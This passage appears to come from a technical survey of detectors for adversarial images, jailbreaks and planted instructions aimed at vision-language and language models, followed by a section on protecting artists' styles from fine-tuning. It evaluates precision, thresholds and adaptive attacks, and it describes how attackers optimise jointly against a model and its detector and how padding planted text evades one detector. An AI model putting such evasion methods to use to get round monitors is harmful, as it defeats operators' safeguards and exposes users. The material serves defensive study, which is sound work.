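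*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) builds a detector from such patterns. It uses 70 general prompts in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The detector computes a picture's score for each prompt, then reduces the 70 scores to 43 numbers. Twenty-eight of these are simple statistics for the categories, such as the average and highest score in each. Others measure how far the scores lie from those of clean pictures, or how much they change when the program slightly shifts the picture, blurs it or alters its contrast.

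Several of the numbers depend on links between prompts of similar meaning. An ordinary picture should get similar scores for closely related prompts. To measure whether it does, the program computes

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

where the sum covers all linked pairs of prompts, sᵢ and sⱼ are the picture's scores for the two prompts, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. If a picture scores 0.30 for one prompt and 0.29 for a close relative, the pair adds almost nothing to E. Scores of 0.30 and 0.10 add 400 times as much. A small neural network learns from clean and perturbed examples how to combine all 43 numbers.

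Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three image encoders on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which are standard sets of small images. Four of their five attacks change pixel values, and the fifth warps the image. When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, AUROC ranged from 0.91 to almost 1. A detector trained only on the usual many-step gradient attack still scored between 0.90 and 0.998 on the other four, which is good evidence that it learned more than the features of a single attack.

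Stability under slight changes was the most useful addition to the category statistics. On CIFAR-10, the category statistics alone caught 74.1% of perturbed images at a false-positive rate of 5%. Adding stability raised this to 88.3%, and the full set caught 92.9%. Measuring stability also takes up most of the computing time, because the encoder has to process three altered copies as well as the original. The full detector took about 30 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 13 for a version without the copies.

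A simpler detector, which uses only the model's confidence in its chosen label, took about 6 milliseconds. It was much less reliable, with an AUROC as low as 0.58 on STL-10, but it sometimes did better than the full detector on Tiny-ImageNet, in one case with an AUROC of 0.995 versus 0.917. An operator should therefore try the simpler detector first on typical inputs.

The detector performed much worse when Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran three attacks that also tried to avoid detection. Its average AUROC was 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, compared with about 0.99 for those attacks in the ordinary tests with the same type of encoder. Four detectors based on distances between image features did even worse, at 0.65 to 0.75. The paper gives few details of how the detector-aware attacks worked, so a more determined attacker might lower the scores further.

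All of these attacks were designed to change a label, and none was a jailbreak. The pictures were also small and showed everyday subjects that fit the seven categories. Medical scans, spreadsheets and screenshots fit none of them well, so an operator who receives many such images would need different prompts and new clean examples.

### Activations inside the model

An operator who runs the model on its own machines can also read its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. A jailbreak is meant to change the final answer, but earlier layers may still have processed the request as dangerous. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a detector that looks for signs of this in the activations. Its training data contain no jailbreaks, only harmless questions and plainly worded dangerous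 ones, each paired with a suitable image.

The detector has two stages. For each layer, a simple classifier learns to estimate the probability that a request is unsafe from that layer's activations e:

C(e) = sigmoid(w · e + b)

The sigmoid function turns the result into a probability, and the weights w and constant b come from training on 100 harmless and 100 dangerous requests. The method drops layers whose classifier is less than 90% accurate. The probabilities from the remaining layers form a profile with one number per layer.

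In the second stage, a small network called an autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct the profiles of 320 harmless requests. It reconstructs familiar profiles well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error indicates an unusual request. The detector can therefore flag attacks that did not exist when its developers trained it.

Liang and colleagues tested the detector on three open models and five types of jailbreak, two of which use perturbed images. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 in every case, and at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught at least 99.8% of attacks. Training took 14 seconds, and each check took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds.

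They also ran MirrorCheck and JailGuard on the same attacks. The table gives AUROC for images made with Qi and colleagues' jailbreak method, along with the average time per input across all attacks.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 2.0–3.1 |
| JailGuard | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 15.2–21.2 |
| Activation detector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25–0.62 |

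MirrorCheck's scores are erratic, as expected of a method that looks for false descriptions. JailGuard did best on CogVLM, but even there it caught only 44% of these images at a false-positive rate of 1%. Detectors with access to a model's internals can also do poorly. GradSafe, an earlier detector that uses the model's gradients, had a perfect AUROC for one type of jailbreak on LLaVA but 0.06 for another, where it ranked nearly all of the attacks as safer than the harmless requests.

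The activation detector's near-perfect figures depend heavily on which harmless questions are in the test. When Liang and colleagues replaced them with questions from MM-Vet2, a harder benchmark that requires several skills at once, the lowest AUROC dropped to 0.89. On LLaVA, harmless MM-Vet2 questions had an average reconstruction error of 0.107, above the researchers' suggested threshold of 0.075, so the detector would flag some of them, and probably many. An operator whose customers ask difficult questions would have to raise the threshold or retrain the autoencoder on similar questions.

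The detector also looks specifically for signs of a dangerous request. If a perturbation makes a model describe a tank as an ambulance, the user's question may be innocent, and there is no clear reason to expect the layer classifiers to flag the input. Liang and colleagues did not test such attacks. They also left for future work attacks that optimise an image to produce harmless-looking activations.

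### Perplexity for text

Text detectors can use a language model to measure how predictable a piece of writing is. In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas proposed using this measure to find optimised suffixes, which are often gibberish and so unlikely to follow an ordinary sentence.

The usual measure is perplexity. A language model reads the text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token tᵢ a probability p based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

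perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. If it gives the six words of "Explain how a bicycle stays upright" the probabilities 0.02, 0.3, 0.2, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, their natural logarithms add up to −14.33. Dividing by 6 and reversing the sign gives 2.39, so the perplexity is exp(2.39), or about 10.9.

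Suppose an attacker adds a garbled suffix of four tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each token adds −9.21 to the sum of log-probabilities, which becomes −51.17. The average negative log-probability over the 10 tokens is now 5.12, and the perplexity rises to about 167. A threshold of 50 would easily separate the two prompts.

The same suffix is harder to detect in a long request. If the four fragments follow 100 tokens of ordinary text as predictable as the bicycle question, the overall perplexity is only about 14. Many filters therefore divide a text into short windows and use the highest perplexity among them. A ten-token window containing the suffix and six ordinary tokens would still score about 167.

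Windows do not help when the attack is fluent. An attacker can have a language model rewrite a request repeatedly until the target complies, perhaps by presenting it as part of a novel. Another language model will usually assign this machine-written text a high probability, so its perplexity can be as low as that of the bicycle question. Innocent text can also have high perplexity. If a customer asks about a bicycle part and includes a serial number made up of four improbable tokens, the calculation gives 167, as it did for the garbled suffix. Program code, chemical formulas, misspellings and languages that were rare in the model's training data can also raise perplexity.

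Zhang and colleagues included a perplexity filter in their tests on 4,000 attack prompts and 6,000 harmless ones. It flagged 99.43% of the attacks but also 94.23% of the harmless prompts, so it hardly distinguished between them. The 12 attack methods did not include the optimised-suffix attack the filter was designed for. Most used readable text, such as role-play scenarios or extra instructions.

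The threshold was also very strict. The researchers set it at 1.51, the highest value for any ten-token window in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. If 1.51 is a perplexity, a prompt would pass only if the model predicted almost every token correctly. If it is the average before taking the exponential, the perplexity is about 4.5, still well below the bicycle question's 10.9. A higher threshold would let more harmless prompts through, but also more of the fluent attacks.

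On the same prompts, JailGuard flagged 86.1% of the attacks and about 14% of the harmless prompts. A third method, which asks a language model whether a prompt is an attack, flagged 87.8% of the attacks but also 37.6% of the harmless prompts. It wrongly flagged a request for red wines to go with steak, apparently because the user wanted the list in "bullets".

### Matching the signal to the attack

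The best signal depends on which attack an operator is most worried about and whether it can read the model's activations. An image moderation service has to worry about false descriptions, so MirrorCheck or response profiles are the natural candidates. A chatbot provider worried about jailbreaks will get more from activations if it runs the model itself. A company that uses another firm's model over the internet usually cannot read activations, so it has to rely on the file, the model's answers and any smaller models it can run alongside.

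Combining detectors covers more attacks, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it can also produce many false alarms. If three detectors each flag 5% of clean inputs, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they flag about 14%. Running a lightweight detector on every input and a more demanding one only on the inputs it flags can limit both computation and false alarms, but any attack the first detector misses gets through. Most of the published results come from attacks designed without considering the detector, and detectors have generally done much worse against attackers who took them into account.

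| Signal | Access needed | Cost per input | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image statistics (FeatureLens) | The image file | 51 simple measurements and a small classifier | Small perturbations; unfamiliar attacks can make the threshold unsuitable |
| Stability under small changes (JailGuard) | The model's answers | Eight runs of the model, 15–21 seconds in one comparison | Perturbations that survive the changes; harmless requests with varied answers |
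| Agreement with the description (MirrorCheck) | The model's answer, an image generator and separate encoders | 1.2–15 seconds | Jailbreaks that leave the description accurate; attackers who know the encoders |
| Responses to general prompts | The CLIP-style model and examples of perturbed images | About 30 milliseconds | Attacks that take the detector into account; images outside the prompt categories |
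| Internal activations | The model's internal numbers | 0.25–0.62 seconds | Difficult but harmless questions; untested on false descriptions |
| Perplexity | A language model that reports probabilities | One run of that model | Fluent attacks; code, serial numbers and other unusual but innocent text |

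## Setting the alarm threshold and testing against an informed attacker

A detector that looks accurate in a paper can be useless on a real service, because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives one million images a day, ten of them adversarial, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On an average day, the detector catches 9.5 of the ten adversarial images and wrongly flags about 10,000 others, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct.

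If π is the share of inputs that are adversarial (the base rate), TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

precision = π × TPR / ( π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR )

When π is tiny, the false-positive rate matters far more than the true-positive rate. Catching all ten adversarial images instead of 9.5 would hardly change the precision, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 5,000 false alarms a day. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. If the operator's staff can review 100 flagged images a day, a rate of about 1 in 11,000 is enough.

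A test set that is half attacks hides the problem. On such a set, the same detector classifies 97% of images correctly, and 99% of its flags are right. Accuracy is also misleading on real traffic, where the detector would be right 99% of the time but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report 94% accuracy and a 5% false-positive rate in a test of their response-profile detector. On the imaginary service, that false-positive rate would mean 50,000 false alarms a day.

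Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how the share of attacks affects detectors that look for AI agents acting on an attacker's planted instructions. In the eleven published evaluations they examined, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions were under attack, and its precision would fall to 0.4% if only 0.1% were. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) gives similar figures for a detector of planted instructions in text. The detector's precision is 89% when one input in ten is an attack, 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand.

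Operators rarely know the base rate of attacks, since they only see the ones they catch. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible base rates.

### Setting the threshold on realistic inputs

Operators usually set the threshold according to the false-positive rate the service can tolerate. They run the detector on a collection of clean inputs and put the threshold where only that share of the scores lies above it. For a rate of 1% and 10,000 clean inputs, that is just below the hundredth-highest score. They then run the detector on known attacks to see what share it catches at that threshold.

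*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes setting thresholds for filters on the input and output of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within false-positive limits, which they set separately for long conversations, single questions, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

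A threshold keeps its false-positive rate only if the clean inputs used to set it resemble real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal values. They set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of written instructions, then ran the detectors on questions that real people had typed into chatbots. One detector flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back down, but some kinds of jailbreak then got through, including some for which the detector had a high AUROC. This can happen because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all harmless prompts.

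Precision also depends on how many of the clean inputs are hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues calculated a precision of 11.7% using only ordinary harmless sessions, and 3.9% using only harmless sessions that resembled attacks. A precision figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which clean inputs they used.

Very low false-positive rates also take a lot of data to confirm. If a detector flags none of n clean inputs, we can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. The best detector in Abbasi and colleagues' main test flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, so its true rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or 4,000 false alarms per million clean images. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 105,000 takes about 315,000 clean images with no false alarms.

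An operator has plenty of recent uploads and doesn't need to label them all. If ten images in a million are adversarial, a random sample of 315,000 contains about three, so nearly everything the detector flags in that sample is a false alarm. Staff can check the flagged images for any that are adversarial.

### What to do with a flagged input

The simplest response to an alarm is to refuse the input. But at the precision in the first example, the service would refuse about a thousand benign images for every adversarial one. Attackers also learn from an immediate refusal that their image failed, so they can try another.

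A gentler response is to re-encode the image, by compressing it or purifying it with a diffusion model, before processing it as usual. An innocent customer's image loses some fine detail, but the customer still gets an answer. Re-encoding only helps if the perturbation is fragile, and many of the perturbations that Jia and colleagues computed against commercial models were not.

The operator can also send flagged inputs to a slower detector or a person for a second check. Suppose the second detector, like the first, catches 95% of adversarial images and flags 1% of clean ones. If the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, false alarms drop from 10,000 to 100 a day, and the service still catches nine of the ten attacks. In practice the mistakes are often related, since a grainy scan that triggers one detector may also trigger the other. The second check should therefore use a different signal.

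Slow methods are also practical as a second check. At 15 seconds per image, MirrorCheck would take 174 days to process a million images but 42 hours to process 10,000 flagged images, which a few machines can finish in a day.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a month-long trial of such a cascade on real traffic to Claude, beginning in December 2025. A check on the model's internal activations, which takes little compute, passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier. The whole system would have refused only 0.05% of requests, and it added 3.5% to the compute used. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with two thresholds, which allow an operator to let inputs with low scores through, act at once on those with very high scores, and run the more compute-intensive check only on those in between.

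The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what is at stake. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of calling a customer back before a large transfer, which may be worthwhile even if most calls prove unnecessary. Checking only at such moments may also raise the base rate of attacks among the cases checked, because attackers concentrate on those moments.

### Attacking the model and the detector together

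All of these calculations assume that attackers carry on as before once the detector is in place. An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the search for a perturbation:

minimise over x′: ‖x′ − x‖² + c × ( L_model(x′) + L_detector(x′) )

The first term keeps the perturbed image x′ close to the original x. L_model falls as the model gets closer to the answer the attacker wants. L_detector falls with the detector's score and reaches zero once the detector accepts the image. The constant c sets the weight of these two losses relative to the size of the change. If the detector is a neural network or another smooth function, the attacker can minimize the whole sum by gradient descent, as in an ordinary attack.

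Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used attacks of this kind on ten detectors for image classifiers, from seven papers of the previous year. They tested the detectors on two standard datasets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and pitted each detector against up to three attackers. The first attacker didn't know that a detector existed. The second knew everything about it. The third knew how the detector worked and how its developers had trained it, but had no copy of it and so had to train a substitute.

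Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers. Against the second attacker, five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. On the colour photographs, the perturbations that got past the detectors were invisible in every case.

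One detector was a second network trained to tell clean images from perturbed ones. It caught 98% of perturbed digits when the attacker did not try to evade it. When the attacker searched for changes that would also fool the detector, every attack succeeded, and the average size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Another detector flagged images whose features were not typical of training images with the same label, but 80% of the perturbed colour photographs scored as more typical than their originals.

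The detector that was hardest to evade ran the classifier many times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and flagged images for which the answers varied. It caught 95% of perturbed photographs when the attacker did not try to evade it. In Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it, it still caught 60% of their images. They traced this failure to their loss function, whose values varied too widely for a gradient search to work well. Using a new loss function, they searched for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and 98% of these attacks succeeded. The changes to the colour photographs had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but were still too small to see.

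When an adaptive attack fails, the detector may be strong or the attack may be badly designed, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

### What strong detection would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides a way to judge claims about detectors without attacking them. It proves that, if computing time is ignored, a detector that works against perturbations up to a given size can be turned into a classifier that correctly labels images with perturbations up to half that size. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed much easier than building such a classifier.

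In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that can label an input or reject it. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and gives every image within distance ε of x either the same label or a rejection. A classifier without the option to reject is robust at distance ε/2 if it correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x. According to the theorem, anyone with a detector robust at ε can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2 without the option to reject.

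The classifier receives a possibly perturbed image x̂ and works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, let x be a clean image on which the detector is robust, and let x̂ be any image within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂ in the first step, the label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search in the second step always finds an image that the detector accepts, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.

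The search may find a different accepted image, x′, first. This image is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is within ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance, so if it accepts x′, it labels it correctly. The classifier therefore outputs the correct label whichever accepted image the search finds.

The result resembles the familiar fact that an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect. The search makes the classifier too slow to be practical. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine settings, so the number of combinations has more than 2,900 digits. The theorem helps check what a detector's developers are implicitly claiming.

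Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. To estimate each detector's robustness cautiously, he added up its rates of false positives, missed attacks and ordinary labelling errors, and subtracted the total from 100%. One detector for CIFAR-10 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% for perturbations up to a distance of 4, so it should handle at least 56% of images correctly. By the theorem, there would then be a classifier that is correct on at least 56% of images at a distance of 2, compared with 10% for the best classifier Tramèr knew of. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any then known, though none of their developers had claimed such an advance.

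The claims could still be true, since a very slow classifier might be more robust than any fast one. But Tramèr points to evidence that robust classifiers are limited more by training data than by computing power, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and later attacks completely broke many of the detectors.

The factor of two also seems about right. Among defences with a mathematically provable minimum level of robustness, the best detector on CIFAR-10 handled 37% of images correctly at 8/255, and the best classifier handled 39% at 4/255.

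### From labels to open-ended answers

The argument that a detector can be used to produce correct answers also holds for vision-language models, even though they can describe a picture correctly in many ways while a classifier has only one right label for it. Suppose a detector rejects every image within ε of a clean picture if the model's answer doesn't suit the clean picture. The search still ends at an accepted image with a suitable answer. So anyone who claims to detect all perturbations up to size ε that cause false descriptions is also claiming to have a slow way to describe images correctly under perturbations up to half that size.

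Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if any neighbour within ε/2 gets a different label. This direction is harder to extend to captioning models, because two neighbouring images may get different captions that are both correct.

The theorem also requires a clean starting image and a true measure of distance. Many jailbreaks have no starting image, since the attacker may type instructions or perturb a picture without limit. Patches are also a problem, because people usually measure them by the size of the altered area. One small patch can change the top left corner of a picture and another can change the bottom right, but no single small patch can change both, so the step in the proof that adds two distances fails.

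Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study attackers who may submit any input, a setting where Tramèr's proof does not apply. For classification, they prove that every learnable task has either a defence that withstands every attacker with far less computing power, or an attack that fools every defender with far less computing power. "Far less" here means roughly the square root of the other side's resources. Their proof treats a disagreement between two models as a sign of error, which is valid only when there is a single correct label.

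For generation, they used cryptography to construct a task that has neither such a defence nor such an attack when the gap in resources is somewhat smaller. On this task, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can beat every defender who relies on a fixed model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues, also from cryptographic assumptions, that screening a language model's prompts and outputs with separate filters faces serious computational barriers. Both papers show what can go wrong in principle, but they don't predict how often a particular detector will miss the attacks a service actually receives.

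### Twelve newer defences

Developers of defences for language models repeated the testing mistakes identified in 2017. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had mainly tested with fixed lists of old attacks or general methods not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and set no tight limit on computing power. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences by hand.

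The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. Four of the defences were detectors that screen text, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. The human competitors did at least as well as the automated attacks. On selected cases, people succeeded every time and an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

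These attacks used text, so they don't directly measure how well detectors of perturbed images work. The experiments also tested whether a determined attacker could succeed, with little attention to the effort required. That effort matters a great deal to an operator, because most services face far more casual attackers than determined ones.

### Imperfect detectors as one layer of defence

Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful, within limits, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that current filters can often block existing jailbreaks, especially those not designed to get past a filter. An attacker who copies a published method may therefore fail and have to spend time and money developing a new one.

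Limiting the number of requests can slow an attacker down. The best-known search for an optimised suffix tries 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. Someone who had to send each candidate to a service that allows 1,000 requests a day would need more than eight months. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) proposes that services also watch for suspicious sequences of requests, which might come from someone probing for a way past the model. Neither measure helps much if the attacker can run the search on an open model and the result also works against the service.

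An operator can also keep the detector's score and threshold secret. An attacker who sees the score can tell whether each small change helped. In their tests of text detectors, Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attack both the score and the decision. A service that returns only a general refusal reveals less, and one that silently passes flagged inputs to a second check may reveal almost nothing.

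Secrecy also has limits. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the random-switching detector on separate data and computed perturbed digits that got past the copy. These also worked against the original 90% of the time, and 98% when the changes were 15% larger. The threshold is worth keeping secret, but the service should still be reasonably safe if it leaks.

The attacks a detector misses can also be as effective as those it catches. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured how often attacks on language models succeeded, using two commercial detectors of planted instructions. Of the attacks the detectors missed, 39% to 44% succeeded, compared with 37% to 46% of those they caught. Systems therefore need another safeguard to limit the damage, such as a rule that an agent may not send money without the user's confirmation.

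If a detector misses 10% of attacks and a separate check on the agent's actions misses 20%, only 2% get past both, provided their failures are unrelated. But an informed attacker will look for an input that gets past both. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several text detectors combined, presumably because similar detectors have similar weaknesses. A check that never reads the attacker's image or text is harder to defeat in the same way.

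### A checklist for judging a published detector

1. Did the researchers test the attacks that worry the operator, and do they give a true-positive rate for each kind? An average over many kinds can hide one that nearly always gets through.
2. What share of attacks does the detector catch at a low, stated false-positive rate? Carlini and Wagner ask for at least the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. A service with millions of inputs needs the figure for a much lower rate.
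3. What would the precision be if one input in a hundred, ten thousand or a hundred thousand were an attack? Readers can calculate this from the two rates even if the paper doesn't.
4. How many clean inputs did the researchers use, and do these include the screenshots, scans and awkward questions that the operator's customers send?
5. Does the detector work on data from another source? One detector in Abbasi and colleagues' study had an AUROC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it on the same collection of agent sessions. After training on a different collection, it scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks in the test collection and in none of the harmless sessions, so the detector could do well there just by recognising the phrases.
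6. Did the researchers attack the model and detector together, and did they revise the attack when it failed? Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included attackers who adapt. Evasion can be very cheap. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the share of attacks that one detector caught from 77% to 3%, though the researchers did not check whether the longer text would still mislead the agent.
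7. Does the claim survive Tramèr's comparison? For small perturbations of images, add the rates of false positives, missed attacks and ordinary errors, and subtract the sum from 100%. If the result is far above what the best robust classifiers achieve at half the distance, the attack was probably too weak.
8. Were the test images realistic? Carlini and Wagner found that detectors tested only on handwritten digits often failed on small colour photographs.
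9. Can other people run the detector? Seven of the ten that Carlini and Wagner studied had no public code, so they had to rebuild them before they could test them.

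## Protecting an artist's style from fine-tuning

Someone who wants to imitate a living artist can download Stable Diffusion, which cost about $600,000 to train, and fine-tune it on a few of the artist's pictures. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan et al., 2023) reports that 20 pictures can be enough, and that fine-tuning took 18 minutes on average on an inexpensive home graphics card. In one early case, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and shared it publicly. An imitator of a famous artist can often skip fine-tuning and just name the artist in the prompt, because the base model was trained on many of the artist's pictures with their name attached.

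Peng and colleagues describe several ways to fine-tune a model. DreamBooth adjusts the model's weights, using a few pictures and a made-up name for the subject or style. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added layers. Textual Inversion learns only a new "word", a list of numbers that stands for the subject in a prompt. A perturbation that disrupts one of these methods may do little against another.

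### Forerunners in face recognition

Several of Glaze's developers had earlier built Fawkes, a tool that protects photographs of people from face recognition. Fawkes perturbs each photograph so that its features move towards those of a different person. A model trained on these photographs learns the wrong features for the person and then fails to recognise them in an unperturbed picture. *Fawkes* (2020) reports 100% protection against models from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, but notes that a future workaround could leave photographs already online unprotected.

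In 2021, other researchers proposed "unlearnable examples", which apply the idea to training data in general. The owner adds a faint signal to the data before publishing it, so that a model trained on the data learns little of use. That same year, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues objected that a trainer can often defeat such protection just by keeping the files until a newer model comes out that the signal doesn't affect. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) cite this objection in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*.

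Fawkes does not work well for art because it was designed for face-recognition models, whose features mostly describe identity. An image generator has to rebuild whole pictures, so its features also record objects, positions and colours. A perturbation that shifts all of these at once uses up its budget on features unrelated to style. Shan and colleagues adapted Fawkes to paintings by shifting each one's features towards those of a random work by another artist. Artists judged the protection successful in only 41% of cases.

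### How Glaze computes a perturbation

Glaze concentrates the change on style by comparing each picture with a version of itself in another style. It works in three steps:

1. **Choose a target style.** Glaze averages the features of the artist's works and does the same for each candidate style. The original tests had 1,119 candidates, such as "Impressionism painting by Monet". Glaze ranks them by their distance from the artist's own average and picks one at random from between the 50th and 75th percentiles. A style that is too close might make no visible difference to the imitations.
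2. **Repaint the picture.** An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, makes a copy of the picture in the target style. The copy shows roughly the same subject in the same places. Nobody publishes it, and it serves only as a goal for the next step.
3. **Compute the perturbation.** Glaze searches for a small change to the original that brings its features close to those of the repainted copy.

If x is the original picture, δ the perturbation, Φ the encoder and Ω(x, T) the copy in target style T, Glaze solves

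minimise over δ: ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α × max( LPIPS(δ) − p, 0 )

The first term measures how far the protected picture's features are from the copy's. The second keeps the change hard to see. LPIPS(δ) is the perceptual distance between the original and the protected picture, and p is the perturbation budget, normally 0.05. At an LPIPS distance of 0.04 the second term is zero, so the search can keep changing the picture without penalty. At 0.07 the term adds 0.02 × α to the total, where the constant α is the weight given to any excess over the budget.

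Because the original and the copy have the same content, most of the difference between their features comes from style. If an artist draws realistic charcoal portraits and the target style is abstract, a model fine-tuned on the protected portraits still trains on portraits with accurate captions, but it learns to associate the artist's name with features of abstract art. Shan and colleagues confirmed that an automatic captioning program could still correctly describe the subjects of protected pictures.

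Glaze can work even when training succeeds, because the model learns the wrong style from the data. It therefore avoids much of the nested optimization problem that makes training-time perturbations hard to compute.

Shan and colleagues also argue that a weakened perturbation protects art better than it protects against face recognition. A face-recognition system outputs a name, which a slight shift in features usually doesn't change. A generator's output varies continuously, so even a partial shift blends two styles and makes an imitator's copy unconvincing. A realistic portrait, for example, might come out with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes.

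### The original evaluation of Glaze

Shan and colleagues imitated four working professional artists and 195 historical painters. The professionals each supplied 26 to 34 private pictures that did not appear in public training datasets, and the researchers used 30 pictures for each historical painter. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 80% of each artist's pictures, then used it to generate new ones in that artist's style. They repeated this with protected pictures, and ran both tests again on DALL·E-mega, a weaker open model.

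Artists judged the results because success is partly a matter of taste. More than 1,100 people, most of them professional artists, participated in the main survey. Participants looked at four imitations beside four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The protection rate is the share who called it "successful" or "very successful". These ratings covered the four professionals and nine of the historical painters.

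| Model and artists | Protection rate without Glaze | Protection rate with Glaze |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, working artists | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, historical painters | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega, working artists | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega, historical painters | 29.8% | 96.8% |

The survey asked artists to rate a tool built to help them, which may have encouraged favourable answers. But they rarely called the protection successful when Stable Diffusion had trained on unprotected pictures, so they evidently saw a large difference when the pictures were protected. Artists also counted the protection as successful if the imitation simply looked bad, not only if it was in the wrong style, which explains why the success rate for DALL·E-mega was about 30% without any protection.

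An automatic check of all 199 artists used a CLIP model to predict the genre of each imitation. The protection counted as successful if the artist's real genre was not among the top three predictions. For Stable Diffusion, the share of successes rose from about 2% to 96%. An early version of the developers' web service used a related check, a CLIP score, to decide whether a perturbation was strong enough. The Glaze Project later dropped it because, by the project's account, the score measured whether the new style was present in the imitations but not how much of the artist's style remained, and that style was sometimes still visible. For the same reason, the artists' ratings are better evidence than the genre check.

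The protection also worked under less favourable conditions. When the artist and the imitator used different encoders, the rate stayed above 90%. It was about 92% against scenario.gg, a commercial service whose model and training method the researchers did not know. When they protected only a quarter of the pictures in the training set, raters still judged the protection successful in 87.2% of ratings.

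### Mist and the choice between encoder and denoiser

Other tools try to spoil the imitation rather than steer it towards a plausible but different style. They can attack the encoder, the denoiser or both.

*Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvDM, an early method that attacks the denoiser. At each step, AdvDM adds random noise to the picture's features, measures how badly the model predicts that noise, and changes the picture slightly to make the prediction worse. It uses different noise each time because a perturbation tuned to one sample of noise might not work on another.

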